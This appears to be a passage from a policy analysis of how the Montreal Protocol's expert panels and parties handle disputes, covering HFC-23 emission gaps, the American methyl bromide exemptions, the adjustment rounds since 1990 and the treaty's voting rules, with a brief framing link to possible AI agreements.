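Factories reported generating 23,809 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2024, releasing about 4 per cent of it and destroying or capturing most of the rest. Air samples indicate much higher emissions, so either about half of the reported amount escaped or factories generated more than they reported. TEAP only questioned whether the official data are complete.

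Much of the evidence concerns China, which reported 938 of the 1,003 tonnes for 2024. For 2023, the Scientific Assessment Panel (2026) estimated that eastern China alone emitted 5,600 tonnes, while the government reported about 900 for the whole country. Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues (2025), in *Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel Response to Decision XXXVI/3*, attribute about 40 per cent of the global gap to eastern China, using measurements from the Gosan station in South Korea. The estimate for 2015 to 2022 is less precise, and IGSD (2024), a research and advocacy institute, cites a range of 18 to 55 per cent. No one knows where the rest of the gap comes from, because large parts of the world have no suitable station.

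The TEAP report also offers some evidence about commercial bias. Its lead authors belonged to the Medical and Chemicals committee, which includes employees of several fluorochemical producers and five members from China, one of them from the environment ministry. They still reached a conclusion that embarrasses the industry and a powerful government. But Western producers have an interest in exposing careless competitors, and the published conclusion names no country. Perhaps a committee that works by consensus could not have gone further. The scientific panel could be more specific because it was reporting where the gas came from.

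Governments have known for years that HFC-23 emissions exceed what countries report. *Emissions of HFC-23 do not reflect commitments made under the Kigali Amendment* (2024) found global emissions of 14,000 tonnes in 2023, about five times what countries had reported for 2021. In Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels*, David Fahey, a co-chair of the scientific panel, said the panel had presented the science for delegates to decide "is this important enough to do something about?"

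The delegates have not agreed that it is. In 2024 the United States and Canada proposed a decision that pointed to eastern China, and China responded with a text about reporting worldwide. The gap was among the more contentious subjects at the 2025 meeting, according to IISD. In November 2026 the parties encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis. This was the fifth year in a row that they had responded to the problem by requesting information.

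The law on HFC-23 is also weaker than it was for CFC-11. Under the Kigali Amendment, countries must destroy HFC-23 from these factories only "to the extent practicable", and they can argue about what is practicable. A large discrepancy does not by itself prove that a particular country has broken the rule.

More monitoring stations would leave less room for dispute. An advisory committee has identified ten locations in southern and south-eastern Asia, southern Africa, the Middle East and central South America. Brazil, South Africa and Viet Nam have expressed interest in hosting a station, and the European Union has been raising €4.5 million. But in July 2026 Saudi Arabia and India insisted that stations are voluntary and must not become a means of policing, and Iran asked whether neighbouring countries within a station's range would have to agree to it. In November the parties could not agree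 on arrangements for host countries and adopted no decision. Scientists can sample a country's emissions from across the border without its permission, but they need a government downwind to let them build a station.

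## When a powerful country disputes the experts: methyl bromide

The expert panels have no veto, so their influence depends on how governments respond to findings they dislike. The most serious dispute over a finding began in 2003. Developed countries had agreed to give up the fumigant methyl bromide by 2005, but the United States wanted to keep using it, in far larger amounts than the experts at first thought justified.

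### The chemical and its deadline

Methyl bromide is a poisonous gas that farmers inject into the soil before planting, mainly for strawberries, tomatoes and other vegetables. It kills weeds, pests and the organisms that cause plant diseases. Flour millers and food processors also fumigate their buildings with it. Its ozone-depleting potential is 0.6.

Gareau (2008), a sociologist who attended the treaty's meetings from 2003 to 2006, explains in *Dangerous Holes in Global Environmental Governance* why California's strawberry growers depended on methyl bromide. Fumigation kept down a fungal wilt that had limited the crop before, so growers could plant densely on the same land year after year with little crop rotation. About 600 growers produced nearly 90 per cent of American strawberries, worth $1.2 billion in 2004.

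The parties added methyl bromide to the treaty in 1992. They later required developed countries to cut production and consumption below their 1991 level by 25 per cent in 1999, 50 per cent in 2001, 70 per cent in 2003 and 100 per cent in 2005. Article 5 parties had until 2015. The 2005 ban exempted uses that the parties agreed were critical. According to NRDC's *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer*, governments and observers expected in 1997 that these exemptions would be tiny.

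### The test for a critical use

The United Nations Environment Programme's *Decision IX/6* gives the test the parties adopted in 1997. A use is critical only if going without methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative. An alternative counts only if it is acceptable for health and the environment and suits the crop and the circumstances of the request.

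A use that passes this test justifies making more of the gas only if three further conditions hold. Users must have taken all feasible steps to limit how much they need and how much escapes. Existing stocks must be insufficient. Someone must be making an appropriate effort to test alternatives and get them approved.

This wording gives the applicant considerable leeway. The government that wants the exemption first decides for itself whether its request meets the test. TEAP reviews whether alternatives exist and whether the further conditions hold, but the parties did not ask it to review market disruption, so no independent expert checks that half of the case. And because an alternative has to suit the particular user, good results in Spain do not show that it would suit a grower on a hillside in California.

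The test for CFC exemptions was stricter. A use of CFCs had to be necessary for health or safety, or critical for the functioning of society. Gareau objects that the methyl bromide test replaced the welfare of society with the market losses of particular users. He has a point, since a strawberry shortage would probably not have met the CFC test.

The parties grant critical-use exemptions by ordinary decisions, not by adjustments. The dispute therefore tests how much weight the experts' advice carries, but not the two-thirds vote, because the parties settled the exemptions by consensus. Without a decision, the ban would have applied in full from 1 January 2005, so the default worked against the applicants.

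### One nomination, from the field to the parties

American growers who want an exemption apply to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The government reviews the applications and sends the parties a national request, known as a nomination, with an amount for each crop or use. The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee, one of TEAP's committees, assesses each nomination and recommends an amount. In 2004 it had 35 members and two co-chairs. The parties then decide, and EPA issues a domestic rule that lets companies produce or import what the parties have allowed. One round can take up to three years, according to EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*.

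For 2005, the strawberry growers wanted almost 2,500 tonnes of methyl bromide to fumigate their fields. In July 2003 the committee declined to recommend any of it. It pointed to 232 projects in developing countries that together had found an alternative about as effective as methyl bromide for every crop and pest they tested, except root rot in ginseng and the preservation of moist fresh dates. The committee also thought growers could stretch their supply by mixing in more chloropicrin, another fumigant, while they switched to alternatives.

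The American delegation answered that soils and climates differ, and that California limits how much of some alternative fumigants growers may use in each township. This was a serious argument, since Jonathan Banks, one of the committee's co-chairs, had told delegates that an alternative works only after people adapt it to local conditions. But other countries had local conditions too, and Chile complained that the same crop could count as a critical use in a rich country while farmers in a poor one had to manage without methyl bromide.

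By October 2003 the committee had put many of the nominations into a new category called "noted". In these cases it could not see why alternatives would fail, but it accepted the government's statement that they would. The category held 47 nominations from nine countries, for 10,514 tonnes, or about two thirds of the total requested. For most of the tonnage, then, the parties had not really received the advice they had asked for.

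The parties failed to agree on the exemptions in Nairobi that November. An American delegate warned that a refusal "could shatter the fragile coalition within the United States" that supported work in international bodies. The parties called an extraordinary meeting for March 2004 and told the committee to sort the "noted" cases again, as recommended, not recommended or impossible to assess.

The committee met in Los Angeles in February and recommended 44 of the 47 nominations, wholly or in part, for a total of 8,511 tonnes. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–26 March 2004* (2004) records Banks's explanation to delegates that the committee had given nominating governments the "benefit of the doubt" where it could not verify a claim from its own knowledge. The committee now recommended about 1,834 tonnes for American field strawberries, which had received nothing in July.

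At the March meeting the California Strawberry Commission asked for more, 1,542 tonnes for its own state, and Banks agreed from the floor. The European Community's delegate objected that Banks was making recommendations as if at an auction, and that European growers had nobody there to bid for them. UNEP's *Report of the First Extraordinary Meeting of the Parties* (2004) records that Banks then withdrew his agreement. He said that he had repeated the growers' figure without meaning to endorse it, and that the committee could not change its advice during a meeting. The parties did not change the American figure and referred the request to the committee's next session.

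Gareau presents Banks's first answer as the moment when the committee gave way, and he leaves out the retraction. The committee had already changed its position in a closed meeting a month earlier, and that change matters more than Banks's answer.

### What the parties approved

The United States originally asked for 39 per cent of its 1991 baseline for 2005. In March 2004 it proposed a three-year deal, which UNEP's *Annex III* reproduces, for 9,446 tonnes in 2005, 8,943 in 2006 and 8,425 in 2007, or about 37, 35 and 33 per cent of the baseline.

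The parties gave the United States an exemption for one year, approving 8,942 tonnes for 2005, or 35 per cent, as the committee had recommended. Across all 11 countries with exemptions, governments had requested 15,838 tonnes and the committee had recommended 13,158. The approved uses add up to 13,436 tonnes, more than the committee recommended, because the parties granted Spain an extra amount for strawberries that the committee had not yet assessed. Two thirds of the total went to the United States.

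The parties also set a separate cap on new production and imports, a compromise between American and European proposals. For the United States this cap was 7,659 tonnes, or 30 per cent of its baseline, so 1,283 tonnes had to come from stocks. But the limit had been 30 per cent since 2003, so the permitted new supply did not fall in the year of the supposed phase-out.

Later in 2004 the parties added to the exemptions for 2005, bringing the American share to 37 per cent. They could not finish the exemptions for 2006 at that meeting and had to hold a second extraordinary meeting in July 2005. After that the exempted amounts fell every year, according to EPA figures.

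| Year | US request (% of 1991 baseline) | Approved by the parties (% of 1991 baseline) | Part of the request approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 39 | 37 | 95% |
| 2006 | 35 | 32 | 91% |
| 2007 | 29 | 26 | 90% |
| 2008 | 23 | 21 | 91% |
| 2009 | 19.5 | 16.7 | 86% |
| 2010 | 13.4 | 12.7 | 95% |
| 2011 | 9.4 | 8.1 | 86% |
| 2012 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 87% |
| 2013 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 88% |

California's strawberry growers stopped fumigating their fields with methyl bromide in 2016, according to UC Santa Cruz's *New study looks at strawberry production in a post-methyl bromide world*. The parties were still granting exemptions to some countries for 2019 and 2020.

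### Whether politics overrode the panel

Critics argue that the United States used its influence to protect an industry. Gareau argues that the real worry was competition, particularly from China, which grew strawberries without methyl bromide and made up for lower yields with more land and cheaper labour. On this view, the technical arguments about soils and slopes disguised protectionism. NRDC told the Nairobi meeting that the committee had found inadequate support for two thirds of the American request, and it later sued EPA over the exemptions.

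In March 2004 the parties adopted the committee's numbers for everything except Spain's strawberries, and the United States got less than it asked for. These figures do not show governments overruling the experts. If there was political influence, it had already reached the committee. In July 2003 the committee recommended nothing for American field strawberries, and by February 2004 it recommended 1,834 tonnes. Between those dates, a powerful government had attacked the committee's report and hinted at consequences, and the parties had told the committee to give definite answers where it had given none.

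A more innocent explanation is that the committee may have come to accept Banks's view that an industry cannot change its methods in a single season, even when a good alternative exists. Local rules also barred growers from using some of the alternatives. But in practice, giving applicants the benefit of the doubt moves the burden of proof from the government that wants an exemption to the experts who doubt it. This helps whoever knows most about the crop, which for California strawberries was the growers.

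The evidence on stocks is harder to explain away. Under the parties' own rules, companies could make new methyl bromide only if existing stocks were insufficient. An environmental group told the March 2004 meeting that American stocks appeared to exceed 40 per cent of the baseline, which would have covered the whole exemption. Campaigners later showed delegates photographs and video of at least 5,700 tonnes, some of it in railway wagons. The American delegation replied that EPA treated the companies' figures as confidential, and that nobody could guarantee that farmers would be able to buy the gas. That may be true, but the confidentiality prevented the committee from checking one of the conditions it was supposed to review, and the parties allowed 7,659 tonnes of new supply anyway.

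Defenders of the exemptions reply that they kept the largest user inside the treaty while its use declined. Its use did decline, with the approved share falling by 94 per cent between 2005 and 2013, and the United States stayed in the treaty. Nobody knows whether it would have left without the exemptions. Gareau describes the American position as a threat to withdraw. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported rumours of a withdrawal but considered them rebutted by renewed high-level commitments to the treaty. The sentence about a fragile coalition is a warning, and a government could have meant it sincerely.

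Yearly review probably contributed to the decline. TEAP had advised that multi-year approvals might discourage growers from adopting alternatives, and the parties followed this advice when they rejected the American three-year plan. That plan would have given the United States 33 per cent of its baseline for 2007. Under yearly review, it asked for only 29 per cent and received 26, roughly 1,800 tonnes less than under the plan. The committee's cuts were modest, since the United States received between 86 and 95 per cent of what it asked for every year. Having to reapply with a phase-out strategy and new evidence on alternatives may have contributed more to the decline than the cuts did.

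Gareau's later article, *Sociology in Global Environmental Governance?* (2017), cites Mayfield and Norman's *Moving away from methyl bromide* (2012), which found that yields, acreage, exports and revenues in California rose while the allocations shrank. Gareau takes this as proof that the industry had exaggerated, but it is weaker evidence than that, because the studies that predicted heavy losses had mostly assumed an abrupt ban, which California never had. Studies of a gradual withdrawal correctly predicted small costs. However, Julie Guthman, a social scientist at UC Santa Cruz, found that the exemptions that slowed the withdrawal also held back the search for substitutes, since growers saw little need to look.

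The dispute also delayed other countries' commitments. The parties were due to agree in 2003 on further interim cuts for developing countries after 2005. Several of these countries refused to discuss the cuts while richer competitors might keep using methyl bromide, and at their March 2004 meeting the parties postponed the decision, "preferably" to no later than 2006.

The figures support the critics' view of the first two years. An exemption of 37 per cent is hard to reconcile with a test meant for exceptional cases, since the country held large stocks and had already been under a 30 per cent limit on new supply. Over the decade, however, the figures support the defenders. The exemptions shrank to almost nothing, and the review helped to reduce them even though the reviewers had at first deferred to the applicant.

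The governments also took more control over the committee's methods. At the end of the March 2004 meeting, the United States and eight other countries declared that only the parties could change the standards for judging nominations. In a 2007 decision published by the Ozone Secretariat, the parties required the experts to explain any significant change of method in writing before making it. This makes it harder for the experts to quietly lower their standard under pressure. It also gives a government that fears a stricter standard time to object before the experts apply it.

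## From assessment to adopted adjustment: the record since 1990

The exemptions for methyl bromide were ordinary decisions, not adjustments. The parties have adopted adjustments at only seven meetings since 1990, but most of the treaty's deep cuts date from those meetings. In London in 1990 they replaced a 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out, and in Montreal in 2007 they brought the HCFC phase-out forward by ten years. Both times the parties had an expert report beforehand and also had to settle who would pay.

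### Six months' notice

Article 2(9) requires six months' notice before a meeting can adopt an adjustment. Governments need that notice because adjustments are not ratified, so any domestic scrutiny has to happen before the delegates meet. With an amendment, a parliament can study the finished text and refuse it.

The United States used the interval in this way in 2007. According to EPA's *Montreal Protocol Amendments*, it submitted its proposal on HCFCs on 14 March. That was three days before the deadline for the meeting, which opened on 17 September. In June EPA published the effects it expected the proposal to have on HCFC consumption and emissions, and asked for public comment, in the notice *Protection of Stratospheric Ozone*.

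The Open-ended Working Group normally meets once during these months. The July 2026 dispute over TEAP's funding estimates illustrates the usual process, although it did not concern an adjustment. According to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, TEAP took questions from all delegates on Monday, a smaller negotiating group took over that evening, and by Wednesday the group was listing the further work it wanted before the November meeting. A government that doubts a number can therefore ask for a new calculation before anyone has to decide.

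The notice gives parties a better idea of a decision's subject than of its wording. In London the parties adopted amended versions of the drafts, and in 2007 a closed group of delegates settled the final percentages on the last evening. Nobody who responded to the American notice in June could have commented on the schedule the parties adopted in September. But a rule that fixed the text six months before the meeting would have left the parties in 2007 with six rival proposals and no way to combine them.

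### Seven rounds

Published counts of the adjustments differ. The Ozone Secretariat lists 14 texts from seven meetings, because the parties often adopted separate texts for separate groups of chemicals. In 1992, for example, one text covered the original CFCs and halons and bound every party, while another covered chemicals added by the London Amendment and bound only the parties that had ratified it. Some writers also count amendments and adjustments together, which is easy to do because the parties adopted both at four of the seven meetings.

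| Meeting | Assessment before it | Main change | In force | Time from report to entry into force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, June 1990 | Panel reports of 1989 | CFCs: 100% cut by 2000 instead of 50% by 1998; halons: 100% cut by 2000 instead of a freeze | March 1991 | About 1½ years |
| Copenhagen, November 1992 | Panel reports of 1991 | End of CFCs moved from 2000 to 1996, and of halons from 2000 to 1994 | September 1993 | Just under 2 years |
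| Vienna, December 1995 | Panel reports of 1994 | Methyl bromide to end in 2010 in developed countries; HCFCs to end in 2040 in developing countries | August 1996 | Just under 2 years |
| Montreal, September 1997 | Panel reports of 1994, with later updates | End of methyl bromide moved from 2010 to 2005; developing countries to follow in 2015 | June 1998 | About 3½ years |
| Beijing, December 1999 | Panel reports of 1998 | Extra production for developing countries to end in 2010 for CFCs and halons, and in 2015 for methyl bromide | Mid-2000 | About 1½ years |
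| Montreal, September 2007 | Panel reports of 2006 and a TEAP study of 2007 | End of HCFCs moved from 2030 to 2020 in developed countries and from 2040 to 2030 in developing ones | First half of 2008 | About 1½ years |
| Quito, November 2018 | TEAP report of 2018 | A few more permitted uses of HCFCs | June 2019 | About 1 year |

The times in the last column are approximate because the panels publish their reports over several months. The gap before the 1997 round is long partly because full assessments follow a four-year cycle, and the most recent one was already three years old.

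The final stage, from adoption to entry into force, has usually taken about the same time. The parties adopted the Vienna adjustments on 7 December 1995, and the UN Secretary-General, as the treaty's depositary, notified governments on 5 February 1996. The United Nations' *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1995) records that they took effect six months later, on 5 August. Notification came eleven weeks after adoption in 1997, according to the United Nations, and six weeks after in 2018, according to its *Adoption of Adjustments*. The Copenhagen adjustments took longer. The United Nations' *Montreal Protocol Handbook* lists them as entering into force on 22 September 1993, ten months after the meeting.

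The Beijing round closed a gap in the earlier deadlines. Developed countries could still make some CFCs after 1996 to supply developing countries, up to 15 per cent of their 1986 production. The parties tied this allowance to the amounts producers had actually made for developing countries from 1995 to 1997, and scheduled cuts to 80 per cent of that level in 2003, 50 per cent in 2005, 15 per cent in 2007 and zero in 2010.

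Friends of the Earth's representative called the Beijing meeting the least successful so far, according to the environmental news site edie, and others thought the parties were losing momentum. The dates in the table partly support this view, with five rounds of adjustments in the first ten years and only two since. But by 1999 there was also less left to tighten, because developed countries had already given up CFCs for nearly all purposes.

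The parties have adopted no adjustment since 2018, though they had an opportunity to. In 2007 they agreed to review in 2025 whether developing countries would need a small HCFC allowance for servicing old equipment after 2030. At the review, the working group kept the allowance and concluded that this required no formal decision, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. The existing schedule stays in force unless the parties change it.

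### London, 1990

Negotiators agreed on the original 50 per cent cut in September 1987, before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic ozone hole. Scientists had settled the question by June 1990, when G.O.P. Obasi, the head of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), summarised the evidence for the delegates. An assessment by WMO, NASA and the UN Environment Programme had confirmed that CFCs caused the spring losses over Antarctica. It had also found that ozone over the middle latitudes of both hemispheres had declined measurably during the previous two decades, by nearly 0.5 per cent a year at stations in central Europe and Canada.

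The Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990) also records Mostafa Tolba, the head of the UN Environment Programme, saying that government, industry and scientific committees all accepted that halving CFC production would not save the ozone layer. He added that the Antarctic hole would take 80 years to close even if all production stopped immediately.

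These findings justified ending CFCs but not in any particular year, since on the science alone it was best to end them immediately. The year 2000 matches the technical advice of the 1989 panel, which had found that countries could cut the five original CFCs by at least 95 per cent by then. The parties raised this to 100 per cent, with interim cuts of 50 per cent in 1995 and 85 per cent in 1997. Halons were also to end in 2000, except for essential uses without an adequate alternative.

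From July 1993 to the end of 2005, the 1987 schedule would have allowed a developed country to consume, in total, 7.75 times the CFCs it used in 1986. The London schedule allowed 2.95 times. The whole reduction came from 1995 onward, because the parties also dropped a 20 per cent cut due in July 1993 and required no cut before 1995.

Many governments wanted a faster schedule. Hansard (1990), the record of the British Parliament, gives the European Community's position a few days before the meeting as a 50 per cent cut by 1991 or 1992, an 85 per cent cut by 1995 or 1996, and an end by 1997 "or at least before 2000". One group of observers in London estimated that the Community's plan would allow about 2 million tonnes of further CFC production worldwide, and that Tolba's would allow 5.5 million. The parties adopted the slower schedule by consensus. Several governments then declared they would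 stop by 1997, and the European Commission said it had accepted the schedule "reluctantly".

The governments that wanted an earlier date got a promise to reopen the question. Under the adjustment, the parties were to review the situation in 1992 "with the objective of accelerating the reduction schedule". In 1991 they gave the technical and economic panels a mandate to study a phase-out in 1997, according to Hansard (1991). At Copenhagen the next year they chose an even earlier date, 1996. The review clause probably made the compromise easier to accept, since those who thought 2000 too late had to wait only two years for another attempt.

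### Paying for participation

An adjustment does not bind states outside the treaty. In 1990 the parties accounted for over 90 per cent of the world's production and consumption of the controlled chemicals, but India and China, with more than a third of the world's population, had not joined. Both were industrialising, and if they had met their demand for refrigerators with CFCs, they could have offset much of the parties' reductions.

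In London, several developing countries said they could not meet the deadlines without more money and technology, and some cited their debts. One representative complained that the treaty required developing countries to hold their production and consumption 70 per cent below the level of developed countries. Another feared that a few companies would make exorbitant profits from the substitutes.

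The parties responded by creating the Multilateral Fund. The Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990) reported that it would have up to $240 million for its first three years. The total depended partly on which countries joined. Britain, for example, offered at least $9 million and said it would pay $15 million if other major consumers became parties. Seven developed and seven developing countries sat on the fund's first executive committee. One large donor agreed on condition that nobody treated the arrangement as a precedent for other negotiations.

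After the parties adopted the package, the Indian and Chinese delegates said they would recommend that their governments join. China announced its accession at the 1991 meeting, where the parties also raised the fund to $200 million. India joined in 1992.

The parties agreed on the cuts and the permanent fund on the same evening, but the two needed different legal instruments. The cuts were adjustments, which took effect on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990). The London Amendment, which wrote the fund into the treaty, needed ratifications and did not enter into force until 10 August 1992. The parties set up an interim fund to cover the 17 months in between. Without it, developing countries would have had only a promise of money while the new controls were already law.

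The arrangement came under strain almost immediately. By the Copenhagen meeting in November 1992, several donors, including France, the United Kingdom and Italy, had fallen behind on their payments, according to the India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines*. Developing countries argued over a proposed $500 million for 1994 to 1996, and India's environment minister said that a country like his could not shorten its schedule any further.

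### The HCFC phase-out of 2007

HCFCs had helped developed countries give up CFCs quickly, and developing countries were now using more of them every year. Under the old rules, developing countries did not have to limit their consumption until 2016, when they would freeze it at its 2015 level. This gave their governments a strong incentive to let consumption grow until then.

Nine governments submitted six competing proposals for a faster phase-out of HCFCs. Argentina and Brazil submitted one jointly, as did Iceland, Norway and Switzerland, while Mauritania, Mauritius, Micronesia and the United States each submitted their own. EIA's *HCFC Phase Out* (2007) called the number unprecedented. The American proposal was to end HCFCs ten years earlier, add intermediate cuts, choose an earlier baseline, and phase out the most damaging HCFCs first. The parties could adopt these four measures individually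 or as a package.

Stephen Andersen, a co-chair of TEAP, told the meeting that TEAP recommended a faster phase-out, which was more direct than its usual advice. But a co-chair of the task force on HCFCs added that the task force had not examined whether the alternatives were cost-effective, and that the benefits would depend on whether they became available. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 17–21 September 2007* (2007) records the European Community's response that alternatives existed for most uses. Kuwait thought a faster phase-out unrealistic, given the growth of Asian cities, and Japan argued that controlling leaks would do as much good.

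The parties adopted the new schedule without waiting for TEAP to fill the gaps. In a separate decision at the same meeting, they asked for a study of alternatives in difficult conditions, such as particular climates and certain mines. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/8* acknowledges that the parties needed more information about developing countries.

The table gives the cuts in consumption before and after the 2007 decision, measured against each group's baseline.

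| From | Developed countries, old | Developed countries, new | Developing countries, old | Developing countries, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 65% | 75% | No limit | No limit |
| 2013 | 65% | 75% | No limit | Freeze |
| 2015 | 90% | 90% | No limit | 10% |
| 2016 | 90% | 90% | Freeze | 10% |
| 2020 | 99.5% | 100%, except servicing | Freeze | 35% |
| 2025 | 99.5% | 100%, except servicing | Freeze | 67.5% |
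| 2030 | 100% | 100% | Freeze | 100%, except servicing |
| 2040 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

For developed countries, the ten-year acceleration changed little. They already had to cut consumption by 99.5 per cent in 2020 and could use the rest only to service existing equipment until 2030. The new rules require a complete phase-out but allow 0.5 per cent for servicing, which is nearly the same. The larger changes were the deeper cut in 2010 and a schedule for ending production, which the treaty had previously only frozen. EFCTC, a European industry body, noted that the decision would hardly affect the European Union, whose law already banned the use of newly made HCFCs from 2010.

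Developing countries took on much more, and they bargained hardest over the baseline. The United States suggested using consumption in 2008 and 2009, while many developing countries wanted 2009 and 2010 or later. If a country used 1,000 tonnes in 2007 and its consumption grew by 10 per cent a year, averaging 2008 and 2009 would give a baseline of 1,155 tonnes, and averaging 2009 and 2010 would give about 1,270. Moving the baseline one year later would therefore raise all the country's later limits by a tenth.

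The new schedule as a whole has a far greater effect. Under the old rules, this country could have frozen its consumption in 2016 at about 2,140 tonnes and used some 51,000 tonnes by the end of 2039. With the 2009–2010 baseline and the new cuts, it can use at most about 11,000 tonnes over the same period.

A closed group of delegates negotiated from Tuesday to Friday, with advice from TEAP and the Multilateral Fund. Early on Friday evening they agreed on the later baseline in return for deeper cuts, and the meeting adopted the result by consensus that night. The United States got most of what it had proposed, but its idea of dealing with the most damaging HCFCs first was kept only as a priority for the fund's projects, and countries can weigh that priority against their national circumstances.

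The parties to the Montreal Protocol spent much of the week negotiating over funding. Brazil and Argentina wanted a legal link between the new cuts and the funding, and Japan was willing to maintain the fund's budget but not to increase it. In *Decision XIX/6*, the parties agreed that funding would be "stable and sufficient to meet all agreed incremental costs". They also told the fund to change its rules on factories built after 1995 and on factories that had already switched from CFCs to HCFCs with the fund's help and would now have to switch again.

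This is weaker than the link Brazil and Argentina had asked for, because the promise of money is in the decision, while the cuts are in an annex that became part of the treaty. Still, the decision describes the funding as part of the basis on which the parties agreed to the cuts. Since the London Amendment, Article 5 has also stated that developing countries' capacity to comply depends on financial help and technology. A government that received too little funding could make a reasonable case for leniency, but it could not treat the limits as void.

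The parties gave the fund almost $1 billion for 2024 to 2026, its largest budget ever, but much less for 2027 to 2029, the last three years before developing countries must end HCFC consumption. If the phase-out falls behind schedule, developing countries will probably cite the promise of "stable" funding, and donors will probably cite the money that the fund had not spent.

### Why the parties tightened the controls

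Scholars disagree about how much the expert findings contributed to these decisions, and the answer affects what an agreement on AI could gain from the ozone model. If governments acted mainly because independent scientists convinced them, good panels might be enough to produce good decisions on other subjects. But if governments acted because substitutes had become cheap and someone else was paying, the same panels would achieve much less on a subject without those advantages.

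The best-known account of scientific influence is *Banning Chlorofluorocarbons* (1992), by the political scientist Peter Haas. He argued that a network of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic officials in several countries, which he called an epistemic community, shared an understanding of the problem and pressed governments to act on it. The 1990 London meeting fits this account fairly well. The evidence against CFCs had become much stronger since 1987, and governments that had settled for partial cuts accepted a ban.

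But the delegations in London had all heard the same evidence and still wanted different dates. The account fits 2007 even less well. The scientific panel told that year's meeting that the Protocol was "working as intended" and that global ozone had stopped declining. Much of the new scientific pressure came from climate research, because HCFCs are also greenhouse gases. The American delegation said that a faster phase-out would do more for the climate than existing measures under the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty then in force. Micronesia and Mauritius, which had each made a proposal, spoke of the danger climate change posed to small islands.

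Edward Parson put more weight on technology in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003). In his account, the technical panels mattered because they brought industry engineers together to solve problems, and so found reductions that no government or single company had known were possible. Each new target then encouraged further innovation, which the next assessment could report. *Landmark Agreement To Strengthen Montreal Protocol Provides Powerful Climate Mitigation*, a law-journal article about the 2007 decision, similarly traces the cuts of 1990 and 1992 to the market for substitutes that the modest controls of 1987 had created.

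The feasibility of replacing CFCs explains the phase-out dates better than the science does. The parties chose 2000 after a panel found a near-total phase-out feasible by then, and they moved to 1996 once companies were replacing CFCs faster than expected. But the panels' influence is hard to separate from that of the companies. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced in March 1988 that it would stop making the chemicals, more than a year before the first technical panel reported. The company was developing substitutes, and a ban would create customers for them. Some of the tightening would probably have happened without any panel, though perhaps later and with more argument about what was possible.

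Other scholars start from what each government stood to gain or lose. Detlef Sprinz and Tapani Vaahtoranta argued in *The Interest-Based Explanation of International Environmental Policy* (1994) that a state pushes for strict rules when it is vulnerable to the damage and can reduce its pollution cheaply. The European Union in 2007 illustrates the second condition, since it asked others to do what its own law already required. The economist Scott Barrett emphasised in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the ozone treaty also changed these incentives. Its trade restrictions made it costly to stay outside, and its fund made it cheaper for poor countries to join.

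The treatment of developing countries is the strongest evidence that money mattered independently of the science. In Vienna in 1995, the parties decided which CFC schedule these countries would follow after their ten-year delay. Scientific opinion favoured the stricter Copenhagen schedule, which would have ended CFCs there in 2006, but the parties chose the London schedule, with a deadline of 2010. A tonne of CFC does the same damage wherever it comes from, so the four extra years can only reflect what these countries could afford and what the donors would pay.

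## The vote: the required majorities and why consensus prevails

The parties reached the bargains of 1990 and 2007 by consensus, although Article 2(9) would have let a large enough majority bind the rest. The voting formula has changed once. The 1987 version gave extra weight to the countries that used the most ozone-depleting chemicals, and the London Amendment replaced it with one that requires support from both developed and developing countries.

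### From shares of consumption to two groups

Both voting rules of 1987 required a two-thirds majority whose members also accounted for a set share of consumption. For an adjustment, that share was at least half of all consumption of controlled chemicals. Article 2(4) of the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* set a higher share, two thirds of CFC consumption, for cancelling the 50 per cent cut due in 1998.

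Suppose two parties to the treaty accounted for 30 and 25 per cent of consumption. Together they could have blocked any new cut, even if every other party wanted it. Abstaining or not attending would have been enough, because the treaty measured support as a share of all parties' consumption, whether or not they voted.

Large consumers could protect the 1998 cut even more easily. The government with 30 per cent would have needed only one ally with another 4 per cent to stop the others from cancelling it. The cut was the default, so it would have taken effect if the parties had not decided otherwise by July 1998. Delay therefore helped governments that wanted to keep the cut, whereas it helps those that oppose a new adjustment. The parties never tested Article 2(4), because in 1990 they replaced the cut with a full phase-out.

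Gehring explains in *International Environmental Regimes*, a legal study written soon after the London meeting, that governments accepted this flexible procedure, with its binding votes, in exchange for milder controls in the 1987 text. The consumption test presumably made the exchange easier for the largest users to accept.

The London Amendment replaced the consumption test with a requirement for a majority in each of the two groups of countries, according to the text reproduced by the Ozone Secretariat.

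| Rule | Votes needed | Further condition | What blocks a decision, apart from more than a third of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987, to adopt an adjustment | Two thirds | Supporters have at least half of total consumption | Parties with more than half of consumption withhold support |
| 1987, to cancel the 50 per cent CFC cut | Two thirds | Supporters have at least two thirds of consumption of those CFCs | Parties with more than a third of that consumption withhold support |
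| Since the London Amendment, to adopt an adjustment | Two thirds | A majority of Article 5 parties voting and a majority of the others voting | Half of the voters in either group vote no |

Developing countries gained the most. They used so few CFCs in 1990 that the old test gave them hardly any weight, and the parties were trying to persuade India and China to join. The new rule gave developing countries a collective veto over future cuts, and they also got the Multilateral Fund. Developed countries kept a veto too, but only as a group, so the largest consumers, such as the United States, lost the extra influence their consumption had given them and now have one vote each, like every other party.

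The old test would also have worked worse over time, because countries that phased out a chemical quickly would have lost voting weight to the slowest ones. By 2007, a few developing countries with large and growing HCFC industries might well have been able to block the phase-out by themselves.

For a while, different parties were under different voting rules. The London Amendment entered into force three months before the Copenhagen meeting of November 1992, and parties that had not ratified it were still under the 1987 rule. A vote at Copenhagen could have started an argument about how to count it, but the question seems never to have come up.

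### Counting 150 votes

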